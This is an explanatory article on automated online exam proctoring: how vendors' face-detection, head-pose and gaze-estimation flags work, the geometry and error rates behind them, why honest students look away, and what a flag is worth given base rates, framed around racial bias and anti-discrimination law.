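# Online Proctoring That Infers Cheating from Gaze: Racial Bias, Access to Education and Anti-Discrimination Law

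## What is automated online proctoring, and what is a flag?

Online proctoring is the remote supervision of exams. The test-taker sits at home or at work, and a webcam, a microphone and a program on the computer replace the invigilator in an exam hall. In automated proctoring, software analyses the video, the sound and the activity on the screen. A flag is a mark the software puts on any moment or session that meets its criteria for suspicion. Universities use such software for course exams, professional bodies for licensing and certification, testing companies for language tests, and employers for hiring.

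Much of the controversy concerns what the software treats as suspicious. Some products flag a student who looks away from the screen, because the student may be reading notes or a phone. Honest students also look away, and critics argue that the software makes more mistakes with darker-skinned faces. In US courts, the options for challenging such mistakes depend largely on who set the exam. A job applicant can challenge a test for its unequal racial effects, but a student mostly cannot.

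### Live, recorded and automated proctoring

In live proctoring, a person watches the test-taker through the webcam in real time and can step in. This is expensive, and one proctor usually watches many screens. Honorlock, which sells proctoring services, warns in its guide *What is online proctoring?* that a proctor monitoring ten or more exams at once will easily miss cheating.

In recording with later review, no one watches the exam live. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (Shih, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes this process for the Duolingo English Test, an online exam of English proficiency. Human proctors review each session afterwards, using the video, the screen recording and the answers. Watching a long exam from start to finish is tedious, so automated flagging software can go through the recording and point the reviewer to particular moments. Toronto Metropolitan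 University tells its students that no human monitors them during an exam of this kind. The recording goes to the instructor or a teaching assistant afterwards.

Vendors combine these modes. In what Honorlock calls hybrid proctoring, the software alerts a live proctor, who decides whether to interrupt. *A Systematic-Narrative Review of Online Proctoring Systems* (Heinrich, 2025), the widest recent comparison, compares 33 products using the descriptions on vendors' websites. Of the 24 described in enough detail to analyse, 21 raised automated flags. Three (HirePro, Iris Invigilation and Proctorstone) went further and let software make some decisions that affect the exam itself, such as refusing entry or ending a session early. Heinrich could not test the products, and most of the descriptions were vague about how much the software does unsupervised, so these counts reflect what companies advertise.

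A lockdown browser is a simpler tool that vendors often sell alongside these services. It blocks other websites and shortcuts such as copy and paste during the exam, and on its own it does not use the camera.

### One session from start to finish

Suppose a student takes a midterm at home under Respondus Monitor, a webcam system that works with the same company's LockDown Browser. Before the exam, the instructor or the university chose to require the software, and the instructor picked a sensitivity level. Respondus describes three levels in its guide for instructors. "Standard" is the default. "Strict" adds a flag for a face that is partly out of the picture. "Relaxed" depends less on seeing the face, and Respondus recommends it for exams in which students write on paper or otherwise look away from their screens. Its competitor Proctorio leaves more to the client. According to Proctorio's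 *Where Machines Assist, Humans Decide*, administrators select which activities count as suspicious, and the overall "suspicion level" stays at zero until they change it.

Next, the student shows a photo ID to the webcam, and a person or a program, depending on the product, compares it with the student's face to check their identity. At Toronto Metropolitan, which uses Respondus Monitor, the system stores the student's picture and ID for the instructor to view. With many products, the student also scans the room with the camera. Respondus Monitor tests at this point whether it can find a face, and if it can't, it records a flag before the student has seen a question.

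During the exam, only the software monitors the student. It uses the webcam video, data from the computer and its network connection, and the student's activity within the exam. Respondus lists flags for a student missing from the frame, several people or a different person in the frame, an attempt to switch to another application, an unplugged webcam, a lost internet connection, and repeated warnings about bad lighting. The list, which Respondus describes as incomplete, has no flag for the direction of the eyes. However, Respondus explains that face detection gets worse when a student turns away from the camera. A long enough turn of the head may therefore register as a missing student, even if the software does not estimate where the eyes are pointing.

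After the student submits the test, the software combines the flags into a priority score. Respondus calls this Review Priority and shows it as low, medium or high on a bar that runs from green to red. The company says that the score depends on the flagged events, "including weights and other adjustments to the data", but its guide gives no values for them. McMaster University's *How do I interpret the Respondus LockDown Browser priority report?* explains that the score also measures the quality of the captured data. University of Houston's *How to Review Test Videos with Respondus Monitor* warns instructors that low light, a window behind the student or a test that lasts less than a minute can lead to a "high", so a student in a dim room can be rated the same as one with a hidden phone. Proctorio gives a percentage, which Cal State Fullerton describes as a quick calculation from the number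 of suspicious frames and the abnormal behaviour detected. The instructor sees the class ranked by this score, from red at the top to green at the bottom.

The instructor then reviews the flags, and vendors emphasize that the judgment is human. "Flags aren't cheating," Respondus tells its customers. Examity's *Flag System* leaves the matter solely to the instructor or administrator once the company has provided its summary and timestamps. Some universities add another human reviewer before the instructor. In two of the three service models that the University of Toronto lists, a human proctor reviews the recording after the exam and writes a report.

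This is accurate about who has the final say, but it leaves out how much the software has determined by then. The priority score steers the instructor towards some recordings, and an instructor who opens only the red sessions will never learn how many green ones contain the same glances and bad lighting. The review also may not happen. Honorlock recommends that administrators use a report on how often anyone reviews the sessions its system has recommended for review, which suggests that some go unreviewed.

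An instructor who concludes that the recording shows misconduct can accuse the student directly or refer the case to the university's disciplinary process. The student may have had no warning. Respondus Monitor alerts students to problems with lighting or camera position during the exam, but Examity does not tell test-takers about their flags during or after it.

### Mistakes, and mistakes that fall unequally

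For a student, a false positive is a flag on someone who did not cheat, and the false positive rate is the share of honest test-takers whom the software flags. Vendors can use a narrower definition. Respondus counts a false positive when the software marks a student as missing although their face is plainly visible in the frame. By that definition, flagging an honest student who leaves the frame to pick up a pencil is a correct detection. A product could therefore have very few false positives by the vendor's definition and still flag a great many honest students.

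Under discrimination law, it also matters who bears such errors and why. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as an instructor reviewing only the recordings of Black students. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule or tool harms one group more than another, whatever anyone intended. Software that applied the same threshold to every face but lost track of dark-skinned faces more often would have a disparate impact. Most complaints about proctoring software are of this type, since hardly anyone alleges that a vendor set out to flag students by race.

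### Finding a face, recognising it and following its eyes

Proctoring software can use three different techniques to raise a flag, and public debate about proctoring regularly confuses them. Face detection determines whether an image contains a face and where it is. Face recognition checks whether a face belongs to a particular person. Gaze estimation uses an image to predict the direction in which the eyes are pointing.

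Face detection, face recognition and gaze estimation fail in different ways. When detection fails, the software marks a student who is sitting in front of the camera as absent, or the student cannot begin the exam. When recognition fails, the software takes the right student for an impostor. When gaze estimation fails, the software records a student who is looking at the screen as looking at the wall. We can learn little about one of these failures from evidence about another. A study in which face recognition misidentifies Black women more often than white men does not establish that a gaze estimator has the same fault, and a proctoring product may not use face recognition. Coghlan, Miller and Paterson (2020), in *Good Proctor or "Big Brother"?*, a philosophical analysis of the technology, noted that face detection was more common in proctoring than face recognition. Honorlock says that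 it does not use facial recognition, but Respondus Monitor's "different person" flag must involve some comparison between faces.

It is often hard to tell which technique a product uses, and vendors have added to the confusion. Proctorio's 2021 guide for exam administrators lists "facial-recognition for head & eye movement" among the recording settings, though software can track head and eye movement without identifying the person. Proctorio's *Misconceptions FAQ* states that the software "does not track eye movements". Heinrich, who read the company's website a few years later, recorded the product both as analysing gaze direction and as stressing that it uses only face detection. The product may have changed between these documents, or the company may use "eye movement" and "gaze" to mean different things. A student who wants to contest a flag for looking away would need to know which technique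 the software used.

Shih and colleagues at Duolingo are more explicit about gaze and more cautious. Their system estimates the test taker's gaze direction in each video frame and plots it as a point, so that a proctor who notices one odd glance can find others like it. They tested it with 11 proctors on 300 sessions, without using the results for certification. The proctors liked the tool, but the study did not measure whether it made their decisions more accurate. The researchers also advise against using the plot alone to decide that somebody looked away, because it shows an angle, not where on the screen the person was looking.

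### How the market grew, and what generative AI has done to it

Heinrich dates computer-based proctoring to the early 2000s, and Coghlan and colleagues date the first platform of the current kind to 2008. The technology was used mainly for distance courses until the COVID-19 pandemic closed campuses and exam halls in the spring of 2020. That April, about half of the 312 respondents to a poll by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, reported using remote proctoring. Professional exams also moved online. ExamSoft's *Higher Ed and Technology During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a company total of more than 14 million exams for 2020 and lists most US state bar exams among its business.

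The best figure for the whole sector still dates from November 2020, when Royce Kimmons and George Veletsianos searched the websites of 2,155 US and Canadian colleges for the names of five leading services. In EDUCAUSE Review's *Proctoring Software in Higher Ed*, they reported finding at least one on 62.9% of the sites. Respondus appeared on 52.4%, ProctorU on 25.7%, Proctorio on 19.6%, Examity on 18.0% and Honorlock on 7.7%. The 62.9% figure is too high as a measure of automated webcam monitoring, because a search for "Respondus" also finds colleges that use only its lockdown browser. The University of Victoria in Canada, for example, supported the browser but refused to approve Respondus Monitor. ProctorU and Examity also sold live human proctoring. A mention on a website may mean that one department uses the service or that the entire campus does.

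EdSurge's *Automated Proctoring Swept In During Pandemic* (2021) described sales of automated proctoring as still robust when students returned to campus, despite student opposition. By then, however, ProctorU had stopped selling detection by AI alone and kept its human proctors.

Generative AI then made unsupervised exams harder to trust. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) reports the case of Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University who allowed take-home exams for the first time after a shooting on campus. The midterm average was 96, while earlier classes had averaged between the 60s and the 80s, and Serrano saw no explanation other than mass cheating. This is only one class, but *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a Cornell survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 US public research universities, which found that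 37% used generative AI at least monthly and 9% admitted to cheating with it. If teachers cannot trust homework or take-home exams, supervised assessment is the obvious alternative.

Greenwood describes professors who are turning to oral and in-person exams rather than webcam supervision, and some of the largest testing bodies have stopped offering most remote exams. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students worldwide according to The Accountant, planned to end most remote exams from March 2026 and now offers them only in countries that have no exam centre. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that cheating methods were advancing faster than the available safeguards. LSAC, the council that runs the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, moved almost all candidates into test centres in August 2026. Krinsky reports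 in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT* that remote candidates made up about 40% of the total but accounted for most of the scores that LSAC held back for security reasons. Closer monitoring of remote candidates could produce part of that gap, so the figures don't measure how often they cheat. Those still allowed to test remotely include people who live more than 180 miles or three hours from a centre, and LSAC gives them a live human proctor.

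Automated flagging therefore seems to be declining in the highest-stakes exams, but ordinary college courses still use it. Current figures for those courses are scarce. Seneca Polytechnic in Toronto told its instructors in 2026 that it had run out of Respondus Monitor licences, a small sign of demand. It had run out even though it endorses the product only for limited purposes, such as programmes whose accreditation requires a proctored exam.

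## How does software decide that a test-taker is looking away?

Some proctoring products estimate where a test-taker's eyes are pointing, some use the angle of the head, and some only check that a face is in the picture. Gaze estimation is the most complex of these methods and includes most of the steps the others use.

### From a webcam image to a flag

Gaze software usually analyses each frame, or still image, of a video separately. It first searches the frame for a face. If it finds one, it locates landmarks, which are recognisable points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose.

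The program then usually crops the image around the landmarks, according to *Appearance-based Gaze Estimation With Deep Learning*, a 2021 review of the field by Cheng, Wang and colleagues. One common rule makes the face crop a square 1.5 times as wide as the largest distance between landmarks, and the eye crop about 1.2 times as wide as the distance between the corners of the eye. If a landmark is misplaced, the later steps therefore use a badly framed image of the eye.

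Many programs also use the landmarks to estimate head pose, which is the head's position and the way it is turned relative to the camera. The direction of gaze depends on both the head and the eyes. A student whose head is turned 20 degrees to the right and whose eyes are turned 20 degrees to the left is looking straight ahead. To make faces easier to compare, a program can redraw the image as if the camera pointed directly at an upright face. It may also convert the image to greyscale and even out the brightness to reduce the effect of lighting. Some newer methods estimate gaze from the whole face without estimating head pose separately.

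A neural network, trained on photographs of people looking in known directions, then predicts two angles. Yaw is the horizontal angle of the gaze and pitch is the vertical one. To compare directions, the software converts the angles into a vector, an arrow of length one. Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, use a standard conversion. With pitch $\theta$ and yaw $\phi$, it is

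$$\mathbf{v} = (-\cos\theta\sin\phi,\ -\sin\theta,\ -\cos\theta\cos\phi)$$

The three numbers are the horizontal, vertical and depth components of the arrow. The minus signs are a convention. The depth axis runs from the camera towards the student, so a student who looks straight into the camera has the vector (0, 0, −1). Looking 16 degrees to one side at the same height gives (−0.28, 0, −0.96).

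Next, the software needs a rule for what counts as "away". The simplest rule is a threshold, such as a yaw of more than 16 degrees in either direction. Shih and colleagues at Duolingo define a machine-only proctor as one that applies a threshold to the predicted direction in every frame to label the frame as looking away or not.

A single frame lasts a fraction of a second and the network's predictions jitter, so the software usually raises a flag only if "away" frames last long enough or occur often enough. Suppose it analyses five frames per second and raises a flag after 15 "away" frames in a row (three seconds). In a 90-minute exam it labels 27,000 frames. If it mislabelled 1% of them at random, it would make about 270 mistakes, but almost never 15 in a row.

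Real errors are less random than this. Cheng and colleagues describe research that found a person-specific bias in most gaze datasets and treated it as impossible to determine from images. If the software always places one student's gaze five degrees too far to the left, the error will be present in all 15 frames and last for the whole exam, so a duration rule that removes jitter can't remove it.

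### Infrared trackers and ordinary webcams

Eye trackers in research laboratories mostly use model-based methods. They shine infrared light at the eye, and a camera records the position of the pupil and the light's reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. The tracker fits a geometric model of the eyeball to these measurements and calculates the line of sight. Eyes differ in the curvature of the cornea and in the angle between the optical axis and the line of sight, so the tracker must be calibrated for each user, who looks at several points at known positions.

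Students at home rarely own an infrared tracker. Appearance-based methods need only an ordinary webcam because the network learns to estimate gaze direction from example images, which makes those examples very important. MPIIGaze, one of the most widely used datasets, contains 213,659 images taken on laptops in daily life over several months, but of only 15 people. GazeCapture contains 2.4 million images of 1,474 people, all taken on phones and tablets.

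Researchers measure the accuracy of either method by its angular error, the angle between the true gaze direction $\mathbf{g}$ and the predicted direction $\hat{\mathbf{g}}$:

$$\text{angular error} = \arccos\left(\frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{g}}}{\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert\,\lVert\hat{\mathbf{g}}\rVert}\right)$$

If a student is looking straight into the camera and the software predicts a yaw of 4 degrees and a pitch of 3, the error is 5 degrees.

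Cheng and colleagues compared nine methods on images from the MPIIGaze participants' laptops and found average errors of 3.7 to 7.3 degrees, or 4.2 to 7.7 cm on the screen. On Gaze360, a harder dataset with a wide range of head positions and distances, the five methods with results had errors of 11 to 15 degrees. These figures are several years old, but *Marker-free eye-gaze estimation using a single image and depth from defocus* (2026) lists similar ones for methods that use ordinary cameras. WebGazer, a browser-based tracker that calibrates itself from the user's mouse clicks, has an error of about 4.2 degrees. Personal calibration reduced the error of one method tested on tablets from 3.6–6.0 degrees to 2.9–4.8 degrees. These are all research systems, and a commercial proctoring product could be more or less accurate.

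### Why an angle is not enough

Whether an error of 5 degrees matters depends on the size of the screen as the student sees it. Take a laptop screen 31 cm wide, with the student's eyes centred in front of it at a distance of 55 cm. Each side edge is 15.5 cm from the centre, so the angle from the centre to the edge is

$$\arctan\left(\frac{15.5}{55}\right) \approx 15.7^\circ$$

The screen therefore spans about 16 degrees either side of centre. If the threshold is set at the screen's edge, an outward error of 5 degrees would make the software classify a student reading anything in the outer 5 cm on either side as looking away. Those two strips make up about a third of the screen's width. A looser threshold would prevent this, but the software would then miss students reading notes stuck to the wall just beside the screen.

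Even a perfect gaze estimate would not be enough to tell whether a student is looking off the screen, because the angle to the screen's edge changes whenever the student moves or uses a different screen.

| Screen and position of the student | Angle to left edge | Angle to right edge |
|---|---:|---:|
| 31 cm laptop screen, centred at 55 cm | 16° | 16° |
| Same screen, leaning in to 40 cm | 21° | 21° |
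| Same screen, leaning back to 80 cm | 11° | 11° |
| Same screen at 55 cm, sitting 10 cm left of centre | 6° | 25° |
| 27-inch monitor, centred at 65 cm | 25° | 25° |

If the software uses a fixed threshold of 16 degrees, it counts a student who leans in and reads the end of a line as looking away. A student who leans back can read notes 7 cm beyond the edge of the screen without being counted as looking away. If a student sits 10 cm to the left of center, the software treats the last 10 cm on the right of the screen as off-screen and notes 10 cm beyond the left edge as on-screen.

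With the screen facing the student squarely, the horizontal point at which the student is looking is

$$x = x_h + d\tan\phi$$

Here $x$ is the distance from the centre of the screen to the point of gaze, $x_h$ is how far the head is to the side, $d$ is the distance from the eyes to the screen and $\phi$ is the yaw, measured from a line at right angles to the screen. The student is looking within the screen's width only if $x$ is at most half that width. The gaze network supplies $\phi$, but the software has to get the other quantities elsewhere.

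The full calculation in Cheng and colleagues' review extends this to three dimensions. It draws a line from the eyes or the centre of the face along the gaze direction and finds where the line meets the plane of the screen. This requires the position of the head and the position and tilt of the screen, all relative to the camera. Software can estimate the head's position from the facial landmarks, but Cheng and colleagues obtain the screen's position through a separate geometric calibration. Locating the screen is easier on a laptop with a built-in camera, because the camera sits in a fixed place above the screen and the software could use the dimensions of that laptop model, but an external webcam or monitor could be anywhere. A student who reads the exam on a monitor to the right of the laptop, while the laptop's camera records, may look far to one side for the entire exam without ever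 looking away from the questions.

A laptop screen 31 cm wide is usually about 17 cm high, with the camera just above it. A student whose eyes are level with the camera has to look about 18 degrees down to read the bottom line, and further down to see the keyboard, scratch paper or a phone in the lap.

A program can avoid much of this geometry by asking the student to look at a few dots on the screen before the exam. This calibration matches the program's predictions to parts of the screen and can also correct some of the error specific to that student. It is reliable only while the student and the screen stay roughly where they were. *Marker-free eye-gaze estimation using a single image and depth from defocus* lists an experiment that used a four-point calibration with one user sitting 80 cm from a webcam. The error was 3.2 degrees, or 5 cm, when the user's head was still. It rose to 4 degrees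 when the user moved sideways and to 5.1 degrees, or 8 cm, when the user turned their head. One person is a very small sample, but students do shift around during a long exam.

### Duolingo's gaze plot

The system that Shih and colleagues described in 2024 instead lets a human proctor decide what counts as "away."

After a test-taker uploads the recording, the model analyzes its frames at a rate that depends on the available computing power. The software converts each prediction into a vector and projects it onto a flat chart called the gaze plot, where each dot represents one frame. The dot for the frame on display is red. A proctor who notices a suspicious glance can select the region around the red dot, and the software highlights in blue every moment on the video timeline with a similar gaze direction. The proctor can then jump to those moments and check whether the test-taker was doing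 the same thing.

Detecting clusters of repeated glances makes some errors less harmful. If the model places all of a test-taker's glances five degrees too far to the left, a cluster of repeated glances still stands out from the rest. With a fixed threshold, the same bias would cause false alarms.

The 11 proctors in the 300-session trial expressed their approval by rating statements from 1 to 5 about whether they felt comfortable using the tool, could easily fit it into their normal work and felt confident that its information was correct. Shih and colleagues planned a more demanding experiment as their next step to measure accuracy.

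They wanted to compare a proctor without the plot, the machine alone with a threshold, and a hybrid in which a proctor uses the plot. Each would mark the parts of a session where the test-taker looked away. A panel of proctors, without the plot, would then judge every interval that at least one of the three had marked, and the majority opinion would serve as the answer key. The scores would be precision, the share of marked intervals that the panel confirmed, and recall, the share of confirmed intervals that the method had found. If $F$ is the score, the hybrid is worthwhile under their definition only if it beats both of its parts:

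$$F(\text{hybrid}) > \max\{F(\text{human}),\ F(\text{machine})\}$$

The answer key has two weaknesses, and Shih and colleagues acknowledge both. The panel never sees an interval that all three methods missed, so recall looks better than it is. The key is also based on proctors' opinions about a video, and they can be wrong about where somebody was looking. Shih and colleagues note that proctors may be less consistent on this task than on others, such as detecting plagiarism. They suggest a better test, in which people take the exam in a controlled setting with a carefully calibrated camera and screen.

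They expected the machine alone to perform poorly. It processes one frame at a time, whereas a proctor has the context of the whole session. It also lacks the calibration to establish where the screen, the camera and the test-taker are relative to each other. The prediction is striking because it comes from a company with an interest in the technology, and because the simplest way to build an automatic flag is to set a threshold on uncalibrated gaze.

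Duolingo has adopted the tool, though it does not appear to have published the comparison. *Building a High Stakes Online Test with Human-in-the-loop AI*, the abstract of a 2024 NeurIPS talk, lists eye-gaze tracking among the signals that help proctors detect cheating. Duolingo's *DET technical manual* (2025) lists eye tracking among the test's security measures and looking away from the screen among the reasons Duolingo can cancel a test. According to Wenborn's *How to avoid Duolingo English Test broken rules* (2026), a sponsored guide produced with Duolingo, looking away is the second most commonly broken rule, but test-takers may look down at the keyboard while typing. Duolingo's manual requires a second camera, usually a phone, that records the computer and keyboard. This camera can show a proctor whether someone who is looking down is typing, which a gaze angle alone does not.

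Proctors, rather than the software, still make the final decision, but accounts differ on how many proctors review each recording. According to the manual, at least two do so independently. TOEFL Resources, a test-preparation site, reported after a question-and-answer session with Duolingo staff that about 90% of tests are reviewed by only one proctor each. The practice may have changed between the two accounts, and Duolingo now says on its blog only that a human proctor reviews every session.

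A later Duolingo experiment tested how well these reviewers catch mistaken alerts, though the alerts concerned typing rather than gaze. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, took two sets of 170 sessions that had already passed review and planted fake warnings that the test-taker was copying text from another source. The proctors did not know about the experiment. In the first study they rejected only 50% of the fake warnings. Duolingo then told proctors to uphold a warning only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video, and in the second study they rejected 71%. They also rejected more of the genuine warnings, up from 9% to 13%, and some of those rejected may have been real cases of cheating.

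Both versions of the guidelines listed "irregular eye movements" among the signs that could support a warning, so a proctor who already suspected copying could have taken an innocent glance as confirmation. The rates may differ for gaze alerts, where the proctor starts from something visible in the video. But even under the better guidelines, trained reviewers with time to replay a recording accepted more than a quarter of the false alarms, so human review may leave a substantial share of gaze software's errors uncorrected.

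### What the vendors say they measure

Duolingo's system is unusually well documented. For most other products, the public evidence is a few sentences on a help page, and these describe very different techniques.

Honorlock says its software only detects whether there is a clear human face in the webcam picture. It flags a picture with no face or several faces. Respondus also bases several of its flags on face detection. It warns that a turned head, bad lighting, baseball caps, hands on the face and highly reflective glasses can make detection less reliable.

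Proctorio's terms are confusing, but what it has called "gaze detection" also appears to be face detection with a timer. In its misconceptions FAQ, the company says it uses gaze detection instead of facial recognition to check whether a test-taker looks away for an extended period, has company or has left. Proctorio's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes the same check for looking away to "facial detection". According to *Does Proctorio use facial recognition?*, a help page from the nursing-education company ATI, the software treats a test-taker as looking away when it detects no face for a set period, but ATI does not say how long that period is.

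Such a system would miss a student who faces the camera but glances sideways at a phone. It could also flag an honest student who bends over a page of calculations long enough for the software to stop detecting their face. The University of Pittsburgh's *Proctorio Support Guide (Instructor)* advises against using Proctorio for open-book exams, because students who look up and down at their notes are more likely to trigger "false flags".

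Constructor Proctor uses head pose. It registers "looking away from the screen" when the test-taker's head is slightly turned to one side, and this flag affects the session's score. Constructor, the company that makes it, does not say how many degrees "slightly" means. By this description, the software would flag a student who turns their head but keeps their eyes on the screen, but not one who moves only their eyes.

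Other vendors do say that their software analyses eye movement. According to HackerRank's *Proctor Mode*, its software for hiring tests analyses eye and head movements to find repeated patterns of looking away and returning. Proctor360's *Gaze Tracking* describes estimating where a candidate is looking from eye and head movement, and treating frequent or sustained glances as suspicious, especially towards one fixed point. By both accounts, the result depends partly on how often the candidate looks away. Neither company's description of the technique mentions calibration.

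One product can therefore flag a glance that another does not. The relevant evidence about errors also differs by product. A finding that gaze estimation is less accurate for one group of people would apply to HackerRank, Proctor360 and Duolingo. For Honorlock, Respondus Monitor and, as far as its documents show, Proctorio, the relevant measure is how often the software fails to find a face.

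## Does looking away show that someone is cheating?

Proctor360 treats frequent or long glances away from the screen as suspicious because, it says, the eyes "stay largely on the screen" in a legitimate exam. But even when the software measures gaze correctly, these glances are evidence of cheating only if cheats look away noticeably more than honest test-takers do.

### Why honest people look away

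People often look away while they think, a habit psychologists call gaze aversion. *Averting the Gaze Disengages the Environment and Facilitates Remembering* (Glenberg, Schroeder and Robertson, 1998) reported five experiments on it. People looked away more often as the questions got harder, and embarrassment could not fully explain this. The usual explanation is that processing what we see competes with thinking, so it helps to look at something dull, such as the ceiling.

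Doherty-Sneddon, Riby and Whittle (2011), in *Gaze aversion as a cognitive load management strategy in autism spectrum disorder*, measured how much of their thinking time children spend looking away. An experimenter sat across from each child and asked 27 mental arithmetic questions, which a teacher had matched to the child's ability. The 20 typically developing children in one comparison group looked away from the experimenter for 70% of their thinking time on easy questions, 88% on medium ones and 92% on hard ones. They looked away for only 19% to 28% of the time while listening to the questions. Autistic children also looked away more when the questions got harder.

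People look away more when a question is harder, and the awkwardness of thinking while someone watches does not seem to fully explain this. In *Gaze aversion* (2005), Doherty-Sneddon and Phelps questioned 36 eight-year-olds either face to face or over a live video link. The children looked away less over video, but the difficulty of the question had a very strong effect in both settings. In *Just look away* (2017), Abeles and Yuval-Greenberg replaced the face with moving patterns and tracked people's eyes while they did sums that they heard rather than read. Participants looked away more during harder sums and not at all during an undemanding naming task. *Reading the mind through the eyes* (2025), by Zehngut and Yuval-Greenberg, reports that people look away while thinking even when they are alone, though they do it more in company.

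The experiment closest to a proctored exam is by Servais, Préa and colleagues, in *Why and When Do You Look Away When Trying to Remember?* They seated 32 adults in front of a plain grey computer screen and asked them, through loudspeakers, to recall events from their own lives. An eye tracker recorded each time they looked off the screen for more than half a second. While searching their memories, 30 of the 32 looked away, and they did so on 39% of the questions. They typically looked away about a second after the question ended, for a median of 6.1 seconds. A rule that flags glances longer than three seconds would catch many of these. One participant looked away on 5% of the questions and another on 91%.

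An observer who compared still images judged that the head had not moved at all in 73% of the glances. Software that relies on head pose or face detection would therefore miss most of them, but software that estimates gaze could record them. Proctor360 recommends ignoring single glances and looking for a pattern, but an honest student who habitually looks down to the left while thinking will produce a repeated pattern too. Of the 30 people who looked away, 20 had a preferred direction, and the most common directions overall were down and down to the left.

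None of these experiments used a written exam. Servais and colleagues' participants had nothing to read on the screen, whereas a student has to look at it to see the question and may be trying not to trigger a flag. The 39% figure therefore can't be applied to an exam. The effect of difficulty probably does carry over, so students who find an exam harder would collect more flags. Keeping their eyes on the screen could also harm students' concentration and performance. Doherty-Sneddon and colleagues cite earlier research in which training children to look away more improved both, although the children were looking away from a face.

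### How far proctors agree

A glance away can mean that a test-taker is thinking or reading notes, so a human has to interpret it. In *Measuring Variability in Proctor Decision Making on High-Stakes Assessments*, Belzak, Lockwood and Attali (2024) studied how much Duolingo English Test proctors differ in their decisions. They found that some proctors were systematically stricter than others, and that these differences resembled personal traits.

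One of the researchers writes on Duolingo's blog that proctors agreed less often about excessive looking away than about plagiarism. The overall variability was small to moderate, comparable to how much medical staff differ when they measure a patient's breathing rate. It also fell over time, by more than half on one measure for looking away. Duolingo had retrained outliers, including proctors who judged too many people to be looking away, and checked the variability every month. The proctors became more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

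The test-taker's nationality may also affect the decision. Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025), in *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, found that Duolingo's proctors were less likely to identify violations by people whose nationality was similar to their own. Belzak and colleagues also estimate that, in the company's experiment with fake copying alerts, proctors using the original guidelines rejected 68% of the alerts about Western test-takers but only 18% of those about Chinese test-takers. Under the revised guidelines the rates were 87% and 71%, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Each group had only 15 to 30 people, so the percentages are uncertain.

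### Trials with known cheats

Researchers can measure accuracy directly if they know who cheated, and the simplest way to know is to ask some students to cheat. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes such an experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Thirty computer science students took a mock exam under Proctorio. Six cheated, five were honest but acted nervously, and 19 behaved as they would in a real exam. Staff who did not know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings, guided by Proctorio's markings.

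The software flagged none of the six cheaters as suspicious, and the human reviewers caught one. It also flagged none of the 24 honest students, while the reviewers wrongly suspected one. Under the default settings, no session reached 60 out of 100, the level that Proctorio treats as high suspicion, so its not flagging honest students is weak evidence that it can tell them from cheaters.

Ranking the sessions by suspicion score did not help much either. Another Dutch university, in Eindhoven, recommended that staff always review the top 20%. At Twente, the top 20% contained one of the six cheats, about what chance would produce. The researchers then used their knowledge of who had cheated to adjust the settings for each cheat, but three of the six still fell outside the top 20%.

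Six cheats is a very small sample. Software that could catch 39% of such cheats would still miss all six about one time in 20, and software that flagged 12% of honest students would flag none of the 24 about as often. The participants were also more technically skilled than most students, and their results did not count towards a grade.

The trial is an even weaker test of gaze flags, because the researchers asked the six cheaters to concentrate on technical methods, partly because an earlier, informal test had suggested that Proctorio could hardly detect cheat sheets. One of them used paper notes and a phone anyway, and the reviewer did not catch him. The reviewers noticed that some students were often flagged for looking away because they were restless or were working out an answer on paper. The webcam showed nothing below the chest, so a reviewer often could not see what was on the desk.

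Proctorio disputed the trial's value. A spokesperson referred Motherboard, a technology news site, to three other studies that covered more disciplines and had larger samples. The product may also have changed since 2021.

*The Accuracy of AI-Based Automatic Proctoring in Online Exams* (Tweissi, Al Etaiwi and Al Eisawi, 2022) covered far more exams. Five human proctors checked an automatic system's results for 244 exam attempts at a university in the Middle East. Eye movement was one of five things the system measured. The researchers counted 74 of the system's 244 decisions (30%) as incorrect. Its average violation score was 36%, against 26% for the human proctors. The 74 decisions were errors only if the human proctors were right, and nobody had independent knowledge of who had cheated.

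*The three-eyed invigilator* reports much better results for an experimental proctoring system. Students acted out six scripted cheating scenarios, and some combinations of the system's models detected 90% of the cheating. Scripted cheating is probably easier to spot than cheating by a student who is trying to hide it. A 90% detection rate is also of limited use if the same settings flag many honest students.

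### What a flag is worth

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged test-takers who did cheat. It depends on the software's accuracy and also on how common cheating is. Let $p$ be the share of test-takers who cheat, $s$ the share of cheats whom the software flags and $f$ the false positive rate. Then

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

If 1,000 people take an exam and 3% of them cheat, there are 30 cheaters and 970 honest test-takers. If the software flags half of the cheaters and 5% of the honest test-takers, it raises 15 true flags and about 49 false ones, so only about 24% of the flagged people cheated. If it flags 12% of the honest test-takers instead, the false flags rise to about 116 and the share of flagged people who cheated falls to about 11%.

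| Share who cheat | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 1% | 15 | 10 | 61% |
| 3% | 5% | 15 | 49 | 24% |
| 3% | 12% | 15 | 116 | 11% |
| 30% | 5% | 150 | 35 | 81% |
| 30% | 12% | 150 | 84 | 64% |

The 1% row uses the false positive rate that Belzak and colleagues estimate for Duolingo's copy-typing detector, which analyses keystrokes rather than gaze. The trials above provide no comparable rate for gaze flags, so the 5% and 12% rates are only illustrations.

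The 3% is also an assumption, and it may be too low. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) cites Newton and Essex's review of surveys, in which 29.9% of students admitted to cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7% during it. If 30% of the class cheats, most flags are correct even at the higher false positive rate. But students who admit to cheating in online exams may not have cheated in every one, so the share in any single exam could be much lower, and an instructor rarely knows which row of the table applies.

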